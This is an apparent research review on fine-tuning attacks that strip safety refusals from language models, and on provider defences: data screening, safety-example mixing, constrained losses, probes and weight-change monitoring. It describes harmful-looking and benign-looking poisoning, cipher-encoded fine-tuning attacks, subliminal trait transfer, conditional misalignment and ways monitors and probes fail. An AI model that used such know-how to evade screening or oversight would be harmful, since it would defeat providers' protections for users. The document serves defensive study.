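The effect of harmful training data on safeguards has not shrunk in the open-weight models that researchers have tested. *RefusalGuard* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2-2B and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on ten harmful examples. Gemma then complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, and the safeguards of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed in the same way.

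In a much broader test, Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each combination. They scored answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers, and counted only tuned models that kept at least 90% of their original result on a general knowledge test. Every model's highest score was above 0.74, including those of five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had specially hardened. This figure overstates the effect of tampering on some models, since Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 beforehand.

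Larger models did no better. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions.

Results for harmless data are more mixed and depend heavily on the training method. Guo and colleagues trained two models on Alpaca, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

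| Model | Method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

LoRA does little to stop harmful examples from weakening safeguards, but it made a large difference here. This is reassuring for customers with a small, harmless file on Microsoft's service, which uses LoRA, but less so for those with thousands of examples. Extra safety training beforehand didn't reliably help. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 256 additional safety examples refused every request in the initial test, but after fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 harmless examples, it answered 24.5% of harmful requests, ten times the rate of the ordinary version.

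Guo and colleagues made more passes through the data, and larger changes to the weights at each step, than in the 2023 experiments, where Llama-2 reached only 16.1% on Alpaca. Larger steps did more damage in those experiments, so the high figures for training all the weights don't show that newer models are more fragile than Llama-2.

Alpaca is also an odd choice for judging the effects of ordinary customers' fine-tuning, because customers usually want a model to do one task well. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA on school mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension, and picked the most accurate version of each, as a customer would. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.1% of the test requests before training and between 3.6% and 7.8% afterwards,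 depending on the task. Qwen-3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on mathematics.

In many of their runs, harmful answers became more common in the first pass or two through the data, then less common. A customer who picks an early checkpoint may therefore get a less safe model than one who picks the final checkpoint.

Their worst figures were partly a measurement error. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3-4B answered even harmful requests with a single letter. The automatic judge labelled many of those letters unsafe, which inflated the model's measured rate of harmful answers to 48.7%. The results also depended on the choice of test. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

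None of these newer measurements covers a current closed model. Frontier models are not open to public tuning, so outsiders cannot check whether they hold up better. No one can repeat the OpenAI part of the 2023 experiment either, because the company switched off all tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

### How much harm could a tuned model do?

A harmfulness rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, but an abuser also needs the answers to work. Suppose one model complies with 90% of requests for help with a difficult attack but gets only 2% of those answers right, while another complies with 30% and gets half of them right. The first gives working help for 1.8% of requests and the second for 15%. GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards was probably closer to the first. It could write hateful text and simple scams, but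 it was unreliable on tasks that required real expertise.

Fine-tuning can also damage the abilities that would make a model dangerous. After Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples, it answered 71% of harmful requests, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 28%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. In Hossain and colleagues' most extreme runs, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on a harder version of that test. Providers can't count on this damage, because the 21 models in Hossain and colleagues' main comparison became harmful with little loss of ability. LoRA, the cheaper method, also did much less damage to Llama's knowledge.

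How much the loss of refusals matters therefore depends mostly on how capable the model already was. Hossain and colleagues note that leading developers have warned that their closed models may be reaching dangerous levels of ability. Fine-tuning such a model on the same ten examples would matter far more than it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, unless output filters caught the harmful answers.

Accidental damage can matter even in a weak model. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a model for a school app without realising that this has removed some of its safety training. Such a mistake can cause harm without anyone having expert knowledge of weapons. The researchers recommend that providers warn customers that guardrails may not survive fine-tuning, and that policymakers encourage companies to share their safety measures so that customers can restore them. Sharing these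 measures looks practical, since Guo and colleagues repaired their models with a few dozen examples, but it would not stop deliberate abusers, who would not apply the repair.

The brief also recommends government guidelines and legal protection for researchers who publish this kind of test. It argues against treating closed models as automatically safer than open-weight ones when customers can fine-tune both.

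### Has anyone misused a fine-tuning service?

There appears to be no public report of anyone outside research using a commercial fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. The known cases of abuse involve ordinary chatbots. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024, for activities such as scams, malicious cyber activity and covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign.

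A scammer like that has little reason to pay for fine-tuning, because a friendly message about golf doesn't trigger a refusal, but people who want malware have more reason. IT Brew (2025) reported that accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups had tried to use ChatGPT to develop tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers, and that the models refused the clearly malicious requests. A fine-tuned model might have complied, but so would an open-weight model that the groups had altered on their own computers, where no provider could watch.

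The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that misuse is rare, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and might never notice an abuser whose tuned model passed every check. Providers could make it much easier to estimate how common misuse is by publishing how many fine-tuning jobs they block and how many tuned models they later switch off for abuse.

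## How much can screening the training data catch?

Data screening usually begins with a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that any developer can use for free. It gives each text a score in 13 categories, a yes or no for each category, and an overall yes or no. If an answer in a training file scores 0.71 for illicit advice, the example is flagged when the threshold for that category is 0.5 but not when it is 0.8.

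A classifier that screens training data has to evaluate the answers as well as the questions. A request for malware looks harmful by itself, but a file that pairs such requests with refusals teaches a model to refuse.

OpenAI's classifier recognises some kinds of harm better than others. OpenAI reports its average precision, which is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, averaged over the detection rates that different thresholds would give. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the classifier scores 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but only 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. This is a weakness for screening fine-tuning data, because an abuser is more likely to want dangerous instructions than violent prose. The figures date from September 2024, and the comparison between categories is rough because the scores also depend on how common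 each kind of harm was in the test data.

### From flagged examples to a rejected file

A service then has to turn thousands of scores into one decision. The simplest rule would reject any file with a flagged example, but that would stop almost every large file. If the classifier wrongly flags a share $q$ of clean examples, and its errors are independent, a clean file of $n$ examples gets at least one flag with probability

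$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a filter wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless examples, and its errors are independent, a clean file of 5,000 examples has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one flag. A service therefore has to accept files with some flags. The table shows how many it must allow at this error rate to reject no more than 1% of clean files.

| Examples in a clean file | Average number of wrong flags | Chance of at least one | Flags the service must allow |
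|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 4 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 11 |
| 100,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 124 |

The allowance falls from 1% of the smallest file to about 0.12% of the largest, so any fixed percentage would be too strict for small files or too loose for large ones. OpenAI evidently tolerates some flagged examples, because it tells customers that a blocked file has "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", according to *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum. It doesn't publish how many it allows.

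This tolerance can let harmful examples through. If five of the 5,000 examples are openly harmful and the classifier flags 90% of such examples, the file will average about 9.5 flags and have about an 81% chance of getting through. With ten harmful examples, the chance falls to about 15%. In the 2023 experiments, ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but they made up the whole file. It is less clear how much a few would do among thousands of harmless ones. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a small number of bad examples was enough whatever the size of the file, though in its own experiments the share of bad examples mattered more than the number.

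A provider can narrow the gap by having a more expensive model reread the flagged examples. In a clean file of 5,000 examples, that means about five extra readings. If the second model wrongly upholds 1 in 100 of these flags, the combined error rate is 1 in 100,000, and the file has only about a 5% chance of keeping any flags. The provider could then set a much smaller allowance. The calculation assumes that the two models make different mistakes, which may be optimistic if one company trained both on similar data.

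*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives each example a weight instead of applying a cut-off, so that suspicious examples count for less in training. It argues that a provider can't know in advance what share of a file is harmful, and that it is hard to choose a cut-off on a continuous scale of scores.

### The limit of pointwise detection

A better classifier doesn't always help. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of single examples in harmless files and $P_1$ their distribution in harmful files. For any test that looks at one example at a time,

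$$\Pr_{P_1}(\text{flag}) - \Pr_{P_0}(\text{flag}) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ give to any set of examples. If the two distributions are the same, the distance is zero, and the test flags examples from harmful and harmless files equally often. This holds for a keyword list, the best available model and a human expert.

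Small differences can still add up in a large file. With a distance of 0.01, a test that flags 0.1% of harmless examples can flag at most 1.1% of those from harmful files. That makes it nearly useless for judging one example, but across 5,000 examples it could produce about 55 flags instead of 5, far above the allowance of 11. Pointwise detection fails when the difference is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between clean files.

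Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that screening can fail in practice, because a harmful job can consist entirely of examples that look harmless. Screening can also miss data that weakens a model's safeguards when there is no attacker. Guo and colleagues' models lost many of their refusals after training on ordinary instructions that no content filter would have reason to flag.

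A model can also pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, which is called subliminal learning. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a model is instructed to be obsessed with cats and writes continuations of number sequences. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too, even though a reviewer checking the file for cats would find only numbers. Earlier researchers reliably found this effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

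### Comparing whole files

Two files can contain the same kinds of examples but differ in how the examples relate to each other. Two rows of 20 coins can differ in the same way. In one row, each coin lands independently, while in the other, the first coin always matches the second, the third always matches the fourth, and so on. Any single coin is heads half the time in both rows, so looking at one coin can't show which row it came from. Comparing the coins in each pair usually can, because all ten pairs would match by chance in only 1 of 1,024 independent rows.

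It is obvious which coins to compare, but not which training examples. A file of 5,000 examples has about 12.5 million pairs, and the pattern that reveals an attack might involve larger groups. A provider that searches for every possible pattern will also find many that occur by chance. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data, some of which looked across many examples, and none reliably stopped their attack.

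Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had a model read the file and predict what training on it would do. GPT-5, given search and sampling tools, typically reads 100 to 200 examples from a file of 1,000 and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. A model then rates how coherently the data pushes towards a particular fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often that fault appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it.

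The researchers tested the system on files it had not seen and on five models stronger than those it had learned from. Its AUROC was 0.801, which is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random case in which the fault increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Frontier models that simply read 100 examples and gave a probability did much worse, and the best scored 0.653.

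Even 0.801 is too low for automatic rejection. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the system was right 69.7% of the time. If its errors were evenly split, it would catch about 14 of the 20 harmful jobs in the earlier one-month example but also flag about 3,000 of the 10,000 harmless ones. It could still help a provider decide which files to examine more closely.

Chen and colleagues also used the system's ratings to find individual bad examples. They took 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of conversations that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter accepts, and removed those that a model flagged using the ratings. On multiple-choice tests, misbehaviour increased least with this filtering in all four models they trained, though in one it tied with a classifier that had no ratings. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misbehaviour rose by 0.09 with this filtering and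 0.13 with none, but the error bars overlapped. It rose by 0.21 after training on a random half of the data, so removing examples is not automatically safer.

An auditing agent can also read the file as one part of a wider investigation, as in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025).

### Measuring the effect on the model

A provider holds the weights, so it can also examine what the data does inside the model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran each training example through an untrained copy of the model and recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer. They averaged these into one list, $\bar{h}$, and added it to the model's internal activity $a$ while the model answered test questions:

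$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha \bar{h}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the alteration. If the altered model answers differently, training on the file may shift the model's answers in the same direction. The researchers tried this on Qwen3-14B with four files that would change its preferences without openly mentioning them. The table shows how often the model named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
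|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing in any of these files. The prediction was close for pandas and the UK, much too small for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The prediction for the panda file took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for training.

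The safety results are weaker than they first appear. The method correctly predicted that four other files would make the model less safe, but it rated the two instruction files riskiest, although they did less damage than the two code files. The researchers also chose the value of $\alpha$ that gave the best result, which a provider could not do before training. Every example in the preference files carried the bias, whereas a real file might mix a few such examples with many ordinary ones.

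Averaging can reveal a slight tendency that many examples share. But like pointwise detection, it can't distinguish two files that contain the same mix of examples and differ only in how those examples relate to each other, because their averages are the same.

Another approach finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice, sometimes called a persona vector, and ranks training examples by how strongly they point in that direction. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that simple measures of this kind performed about as well as standard methods for tracing behaviour to training data, and ran more than ten times faster. In one test, which trained Qwen2.5-7B on a public collection of conversations, two such measures gave comparable results, one of them a persona-vector measure called projection difference. *Concept Influence* reports that training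 on only the "safest" 5% of the data, as ranked by the better measure, produced a model as capable as one trained on all of it, with substantially less malicious behaviour. A developer might accept such heavy filtering of its own data, but a provider can hardly discard 95% of a customer's file.

Milder filtering is less reliable. *DataShield* (2026) removed the riskiest 20% from samples of Alpaca and Dolly. Filtering methods that used the model's internal activity worked better than the alternatives, but some models still ended up much less safe than before training. The full Alpaca sample did no obvious harm to Llama 3's safety but severely weakened Qwen2.5's, so a provider can't judge a file properly without considering which model the customer wants to train.

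*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post about the open model OLMo, reports the most discouraging result. It tested AI judges, probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) and several other methods of choosing which training examples to remove. On most behaviours, none did better than removing examples at random. For example, removing the 10% of documents that the methods selected didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". However, an AI judge and a probe did find clearly bad data that had been mixed into harmless data. Filtering seems to work best when a distinct group of examples causes the problem.

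The training examples that cause a fault are easier to find once the fault is known. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a version of OLMo 2 7B that learned during preference tuning to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Probes identified the examples responsible, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. A provider could use this method to help an honest customer fix a training file, but the provider would have to train the faulty model first.

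In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported an early warning sign of misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of insecure code or bad health advice. Activity in the model linked to a "toxic persona" rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while tests of its behaviour still showed no misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

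### Following an account over time

A provider can also combine evidence from several fine-tuning jobs. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls a defence stateful if it keeps a record of a user's past queries and the model's responses, and blocks the user when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. For fine-tuning, the record could include rejected files. Suppose a screen wrongly rejects 0.5% of clean files and rejects 90% of harmful ones. If attempts were independent, an honest customer would get two or more rejections in five jobs about once in 4,000 cases, while an abuser would get them 99.95% of the time.

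An abuser could open new accounts, so a provider may need to look for similarities between customers. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the requests together. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, while the best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate of 1.47%. When the ratio was ten to one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%, at false positive rates of about 2% to 3%.

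These tests involved AI agents doing cyber security tasks, and nobody appears to have published a similar test on fine-tuning jobs. Fine-tuning jobs may be easier to screen in one respect, since a service handles far fewer files than prompts and can spend more on comparing them. But harmful jobs may be much rarer than one in 100, and the monitor's advantage in the tests shrank as harmless traffic grew.

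### When honest customers are blocked

Customers have complained for years on OpenAI's forum about rejections of their training files that they can't explain. Their posts can't show how often this happens, because people whose files pass have little reason to write, and outsiders usually can't inspect the data.

In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic studying political discourse reported that GPT-4o mini's screening rejected a file containing some crude language, although the same task had worked with GPT-3.5. Support staff suggested removing the problematic examples, but the researcher feared the results would no longer be comparable. The screening also refused SemEval 2018, a public benchmark of political opinions on Twitter. Another customer removed 17 of 900 examples after OpenAI's public classifier flagged them, but the rest still failed.

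Several people describe the same mismatch, in which OpenAI blocks training files that its public classifier passes. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* set the classifier's threshold at 0.001, and it flagged nothing. Posts in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* and *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* describe similar cases. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer says OpenAI blocked data it had accepted in earlier jobs.

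OpenAI may use a different classifier for fine-tuning, or a check on the whole file. Its rejection message lists another possible reason, that the file "attempts to create model outputs" that break the rules, which suggests a broader check than counting flags. If so, the kind of check needed to supplement pointwise detection may have rejected some of these customers' files, and they had no way to tell what it found.

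Microsoft's screening message gives more detail. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) quotes one that reports "violence (70)" and offers samples of the harmful lines. Ayala's organisation had permission to change its content filters but not this check, and said its classifier needed the harmful examples.

Human review can sometimes resolve a disputed block. In the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone with access to customers' files acknowledged that OpenAI's systems "can incorrectly block images", found the file in question and offered to identify the affected examples. One customer counted roughly 100 wrongly blocked images in 22,000, or about 0.5%. One participant wished for "better precision around which datasets were harmful" and mentioned a trust tier, in which OpenAI reviews what its partners are doing.

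These complaints also undermine the assumption that errors are independent. A classifier that wrongly flags one political insult will probably flag hundreds like it, so the same honest customer may fail repeatedly. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer reported having to cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it. In an account's history, that could look much like an abuser testing the screen.

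## Can the training run be constrained or monitored?

After accepting a training file, a provider can still change the training so that harmful examples do less damage, or leave the training alone and watch the model for signs of harm. Changing the training protects against harmful files that screening missed, but it also affects every honest customer. Monitoring doesn't affect what the model learns, but someone has to decide how to respond to each warning.

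### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest change is to add examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. If $D$ is the customer's file and $S$ is the set of safety examples, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \; - \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The second sum grows when the model becomes less likely to refuse, so updates that weaken refusals now have a cost.

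A model can still learn to refuse harmful requests in one style of prompt and comply with them in another. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, therefore had a second language model rewrite the safety examples in the format and style of the customer's data. They tested this on GPT-3.5 with PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service as customers and added the safety examples to the training file themselves.

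Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on one harmless-looking file, designed to weaken safeguards, raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 56.0%. Mixing in standard safety examples at a rate of 10% lowered this to 23.9%, and using rewritten ones lowered it to 0%. An honest customer would have lost no accuracy on this task, since training on the unaltered questions gave 86.9% accuracy without safety examples and 89.1% with the rewritten ones. In most tests on Llama-2 7B, a mixing rate of 1% kept harmful answers below 5%.

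The provider has to rewrite the safety examples for each customer, and the resulting models tend to refuse harmless questions, such as "How do I shoot a photo?", more often than models trained with standard safety examples. Eiras and colleagues also warn that someone could design a file to corrupt the rewriting.

Adding harmless data can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment on its own. On standard test questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 ordinary conversations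 afterwards didn't solve the problem either. The results show that a provider can't judge a mixture by standard questions alone. They don't directly test Eiras and colleagues' method, because the ordinary conversations weren't rewritten to resemble the code.

### Protecting the first words

Since harmful examples change the opening words of an answer most, a provider could limit how far those words may change. Qi and colleagues tried this with the loss

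$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The number $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is at position $t$. In practice, the loss multiplies the ordinary training signal for each token by a weight, which works out as

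$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (p_\theta / p_0)^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training, $p_\theta$ equals $p_0$ and every weight is 1. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made the third token ten times as likely, that token's weight is 2/(1 + 100), or about 0.02. A token after the fifth that has also become ten times as likely still has a weight of 0.89. Training therefore almost stops changing the opening but continues to change the rest.

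Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 1.5% of harmful requests. After training on 100 harmful examples, it answered 88.9% with ordinary training and 4.6% with this loss. For Gemma-1.1-7B, the figures were 1.8%, 81.6% and 1.9%. The constraint also limited some useful training. On school mathematics, ordinary training raised Llama-2's score from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained training raised it to 37.4%, about a quarter less improvement. Gemma did as well on the same task with the constraint as without it, and both models summarised conversations about as well as they did after ordinary training.

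Qi and colleagues expected that attackers might adapt to this defence. It is strict about only the first five tokens, and harmful text can appear later in an answer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* addresses this weakness by comparing a safety-trained model with its base version to find which tokens matter most for safety, instead of assuming they come first.

### Comparing each word with two other models

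An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, drop the assumption about position altogether. Their method, DR-SFT, uses two reference models. One is the original model with its safeguards, and the other is a copy whose safeguards the provider has deliberately removed. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left( \log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{safe}}} - \eta_t \log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{unsafe}}} \right)\right)$$

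where $p_\theta$, $p_{\text{safe}}$ and $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the two references give to token $y_t$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the constraint. The number $\eta_t$ is −1 if the safe reference finds the token at least as likely as the unsafe one does, and approaches 1 if the unsafe reference finds it far more likely. The researchers used a very small $\beta$ of 0.001, at which the loss roughly multiplies the ordinary training signal for each token by

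$$w_t \approx \min\!\left(1, \; \frac{2\,p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{safe}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}}\right)$$

If the safe and unsafe reference models both give a token a probability of 0.5, the model being fine-tuned learns from it as usual. If the safe one gives it 0.001 and the unsafe one 0.5, the token's weight is about 0.004, so the model being fine-tuned learns almost nothing from it.

An and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with the constraint on opening words. They used both openly harmful examples and examples that hid harmful material among mathematics problems or conversation summaries. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers after training.

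| Model | Harmful material | Ordinary training | First words protected | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Open | 87.8% | 25.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Hidden in mathematics | 42.2% | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Hidden in summaries | 77.2% | 74.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Open | 95.1% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hidden in mathematics | 81.2% | 51.8% | 33.3% |
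| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hidden in summaries | 83.3% | 74.1% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | Open | 91.5% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | Hidden in mathematics | 91.5% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | Hidden in summaries | 90.0% | 82.7% | 75.4% |

Even on openly harmful data, the constraint on opening words did worse here than in the original experiment, with Llama-2 giving harmful answers 25.2% of the time instead of 4.6%. The two groups may have used different training settings, and An and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. The defences did much worse when the harmful material was hidden. DR-SFT did best in every row, but Gemma still answered three quarters of harmful requests in the worst case.

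DR-SFT reduced task performance only slightly. Models trained with it on harmless conversation summaries scored 1.2 to 3.2 points below the roughly 51 points reached with ordinary training. A larger problem is that the unsafe reference model must have learned the kind of harm in the customer's file. If it hasn't, the two reference models treat the harmful tokens alike, and those tokens get their full weight in training. The provider also has to build and guard a model without safeguards, which would be worth stealing.

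### Giving harmful examples less influence

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, reduce the weight of whole examples instead of single tokens. Their method begins before any customer arrives. The provider trains the model to keep the following quantity small:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi - \theta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

Here $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful examples that the provider keeps for this purpose, and $\phi$ is any set of weights within distance $\rho$ of the current weights $\theta$. The difference measures how much better the model could get at harmful answers through a small change to its weights. If it is close to zero, the first few updates on a customer's harmful examples will have little effect. The provider also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update.

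During the customer's job, the system takes each batch of examples and compares the answer to be learned, $y_i$, with a stock refusal, $y_r$:

$$r_i = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The score $r_i$ is low when the model favors refusing prompt $x_i$ over giving the customer's answer. The weight $w_i$ is that example's share of the update, $j$ runs over the examples in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the scores affect the weights. With $\tau = 1$ and a batch of two examples scoring 2 and −2, the first gets 98% of the weight and the second 2%.

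The researchers trained three models on 1,000 examples, 80% of them school mathematics and 20% harmful. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with Antibody.

| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, Antibody | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 14.5% | 0.6% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.1% | 0.9% | 56.7% | 57.4% |

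The defence's apparent improvement in mathematics comes from the preparation. On Llama-2, preparing the model to reduce $L_{\text{sharp}}$ raised accuracy to 16.0%, and adding the weights then lowered it to 13.8%. The protection was also much weaker when the harmless examples were general instructions, with harmful answers falling only from 39.5% to 24.2%. General instructions may look more like harmful requests than mathematics problems do, which would make the two harder to separate.

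The weights in a batch always add up to one, so if every example is harmful, the system can only divide the update among them, not make it smaller. The researchers tested files with up to 25% harmful examples, so they didn't test this case. A provider facing it would have to rely on data screening, which should work well when most of a file is openly harmful. The harmful examples used for preparation, the attack and the final test all came from BeaverTails, a public collection, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of harm.

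Of the four methods, outside researchers can test only safety examples on a commercial service, because they can add them to the training file. The other three require changing the loss, which customers of a managed service can't do. All the evidence for those three therefore comes from open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Providers could test them on larger closed models, but OpenAI's and Microsoft's published descriptions of their services don't mention any of the three.

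### Watching the model as it trains

A customer of a managed service can't use the model until the provider releases it, so stopping a harmful job halfway saves computing time but is no safer than blocking the finished model. Monitoring can also show how a behaviour developed, which a single test at the end can't.

One option is to monitor the model's internal activity with a probe. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested one on versions of Llama 3.1 70B that had learned to answer harmful requests in encoded text. The probe correctly classified between 96.8% and 100% of the requests in each of seven encodings, three of which were new to it. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught at most 0.2% of the requests in any encoding. A Claude model instructed to look for encoded messages caught every request in five encodings but only 45.8% in the hardest. The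 probe was also at least 99.6% accurate on models trained for harmless purposes.

That experiment applied the probe to finished models in use, but a provider could run the same probe on checkpoints during training. The probe had to be trained on several differently tuned models, including some that used encoded text, and the experiment didn't test it against attackers who tried to evade it.

A probe can also become outdated, because training changes the internal activity it reads. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studied an extreme case, in which a model was trained to satisfy a probe. After 400 updates to a Mistral model, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, which is worse than guessing. New probes fitted to the changed model scored between 0.83 and 0.87. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) also found that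 retraining probes restored high accuracy. A customer who never sees the provider's probe can't train against it so directly, but refitting probes for each job would still be a sensible precaution.

The change in the weights is another source of evidence. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a layer's weights after and before training. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits it into simple parts:

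$$\Delta W = \sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each pair of directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ describes one change in how the layer responds, and $s_i$ is the size of that change. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the largest changes correspond to newly learned behaviours. They examined released models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families and could tell that developers had trained them on material such as mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

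This method needs neither the training data nor a list of expected harms. It should suit services that use LoRA, because a rank-8 add-on has at most eight such parts in each layer. The method finds what is new without showing whether it is dangerous, so a person or another model still has to interpret the results.

### When to test a checkpoint

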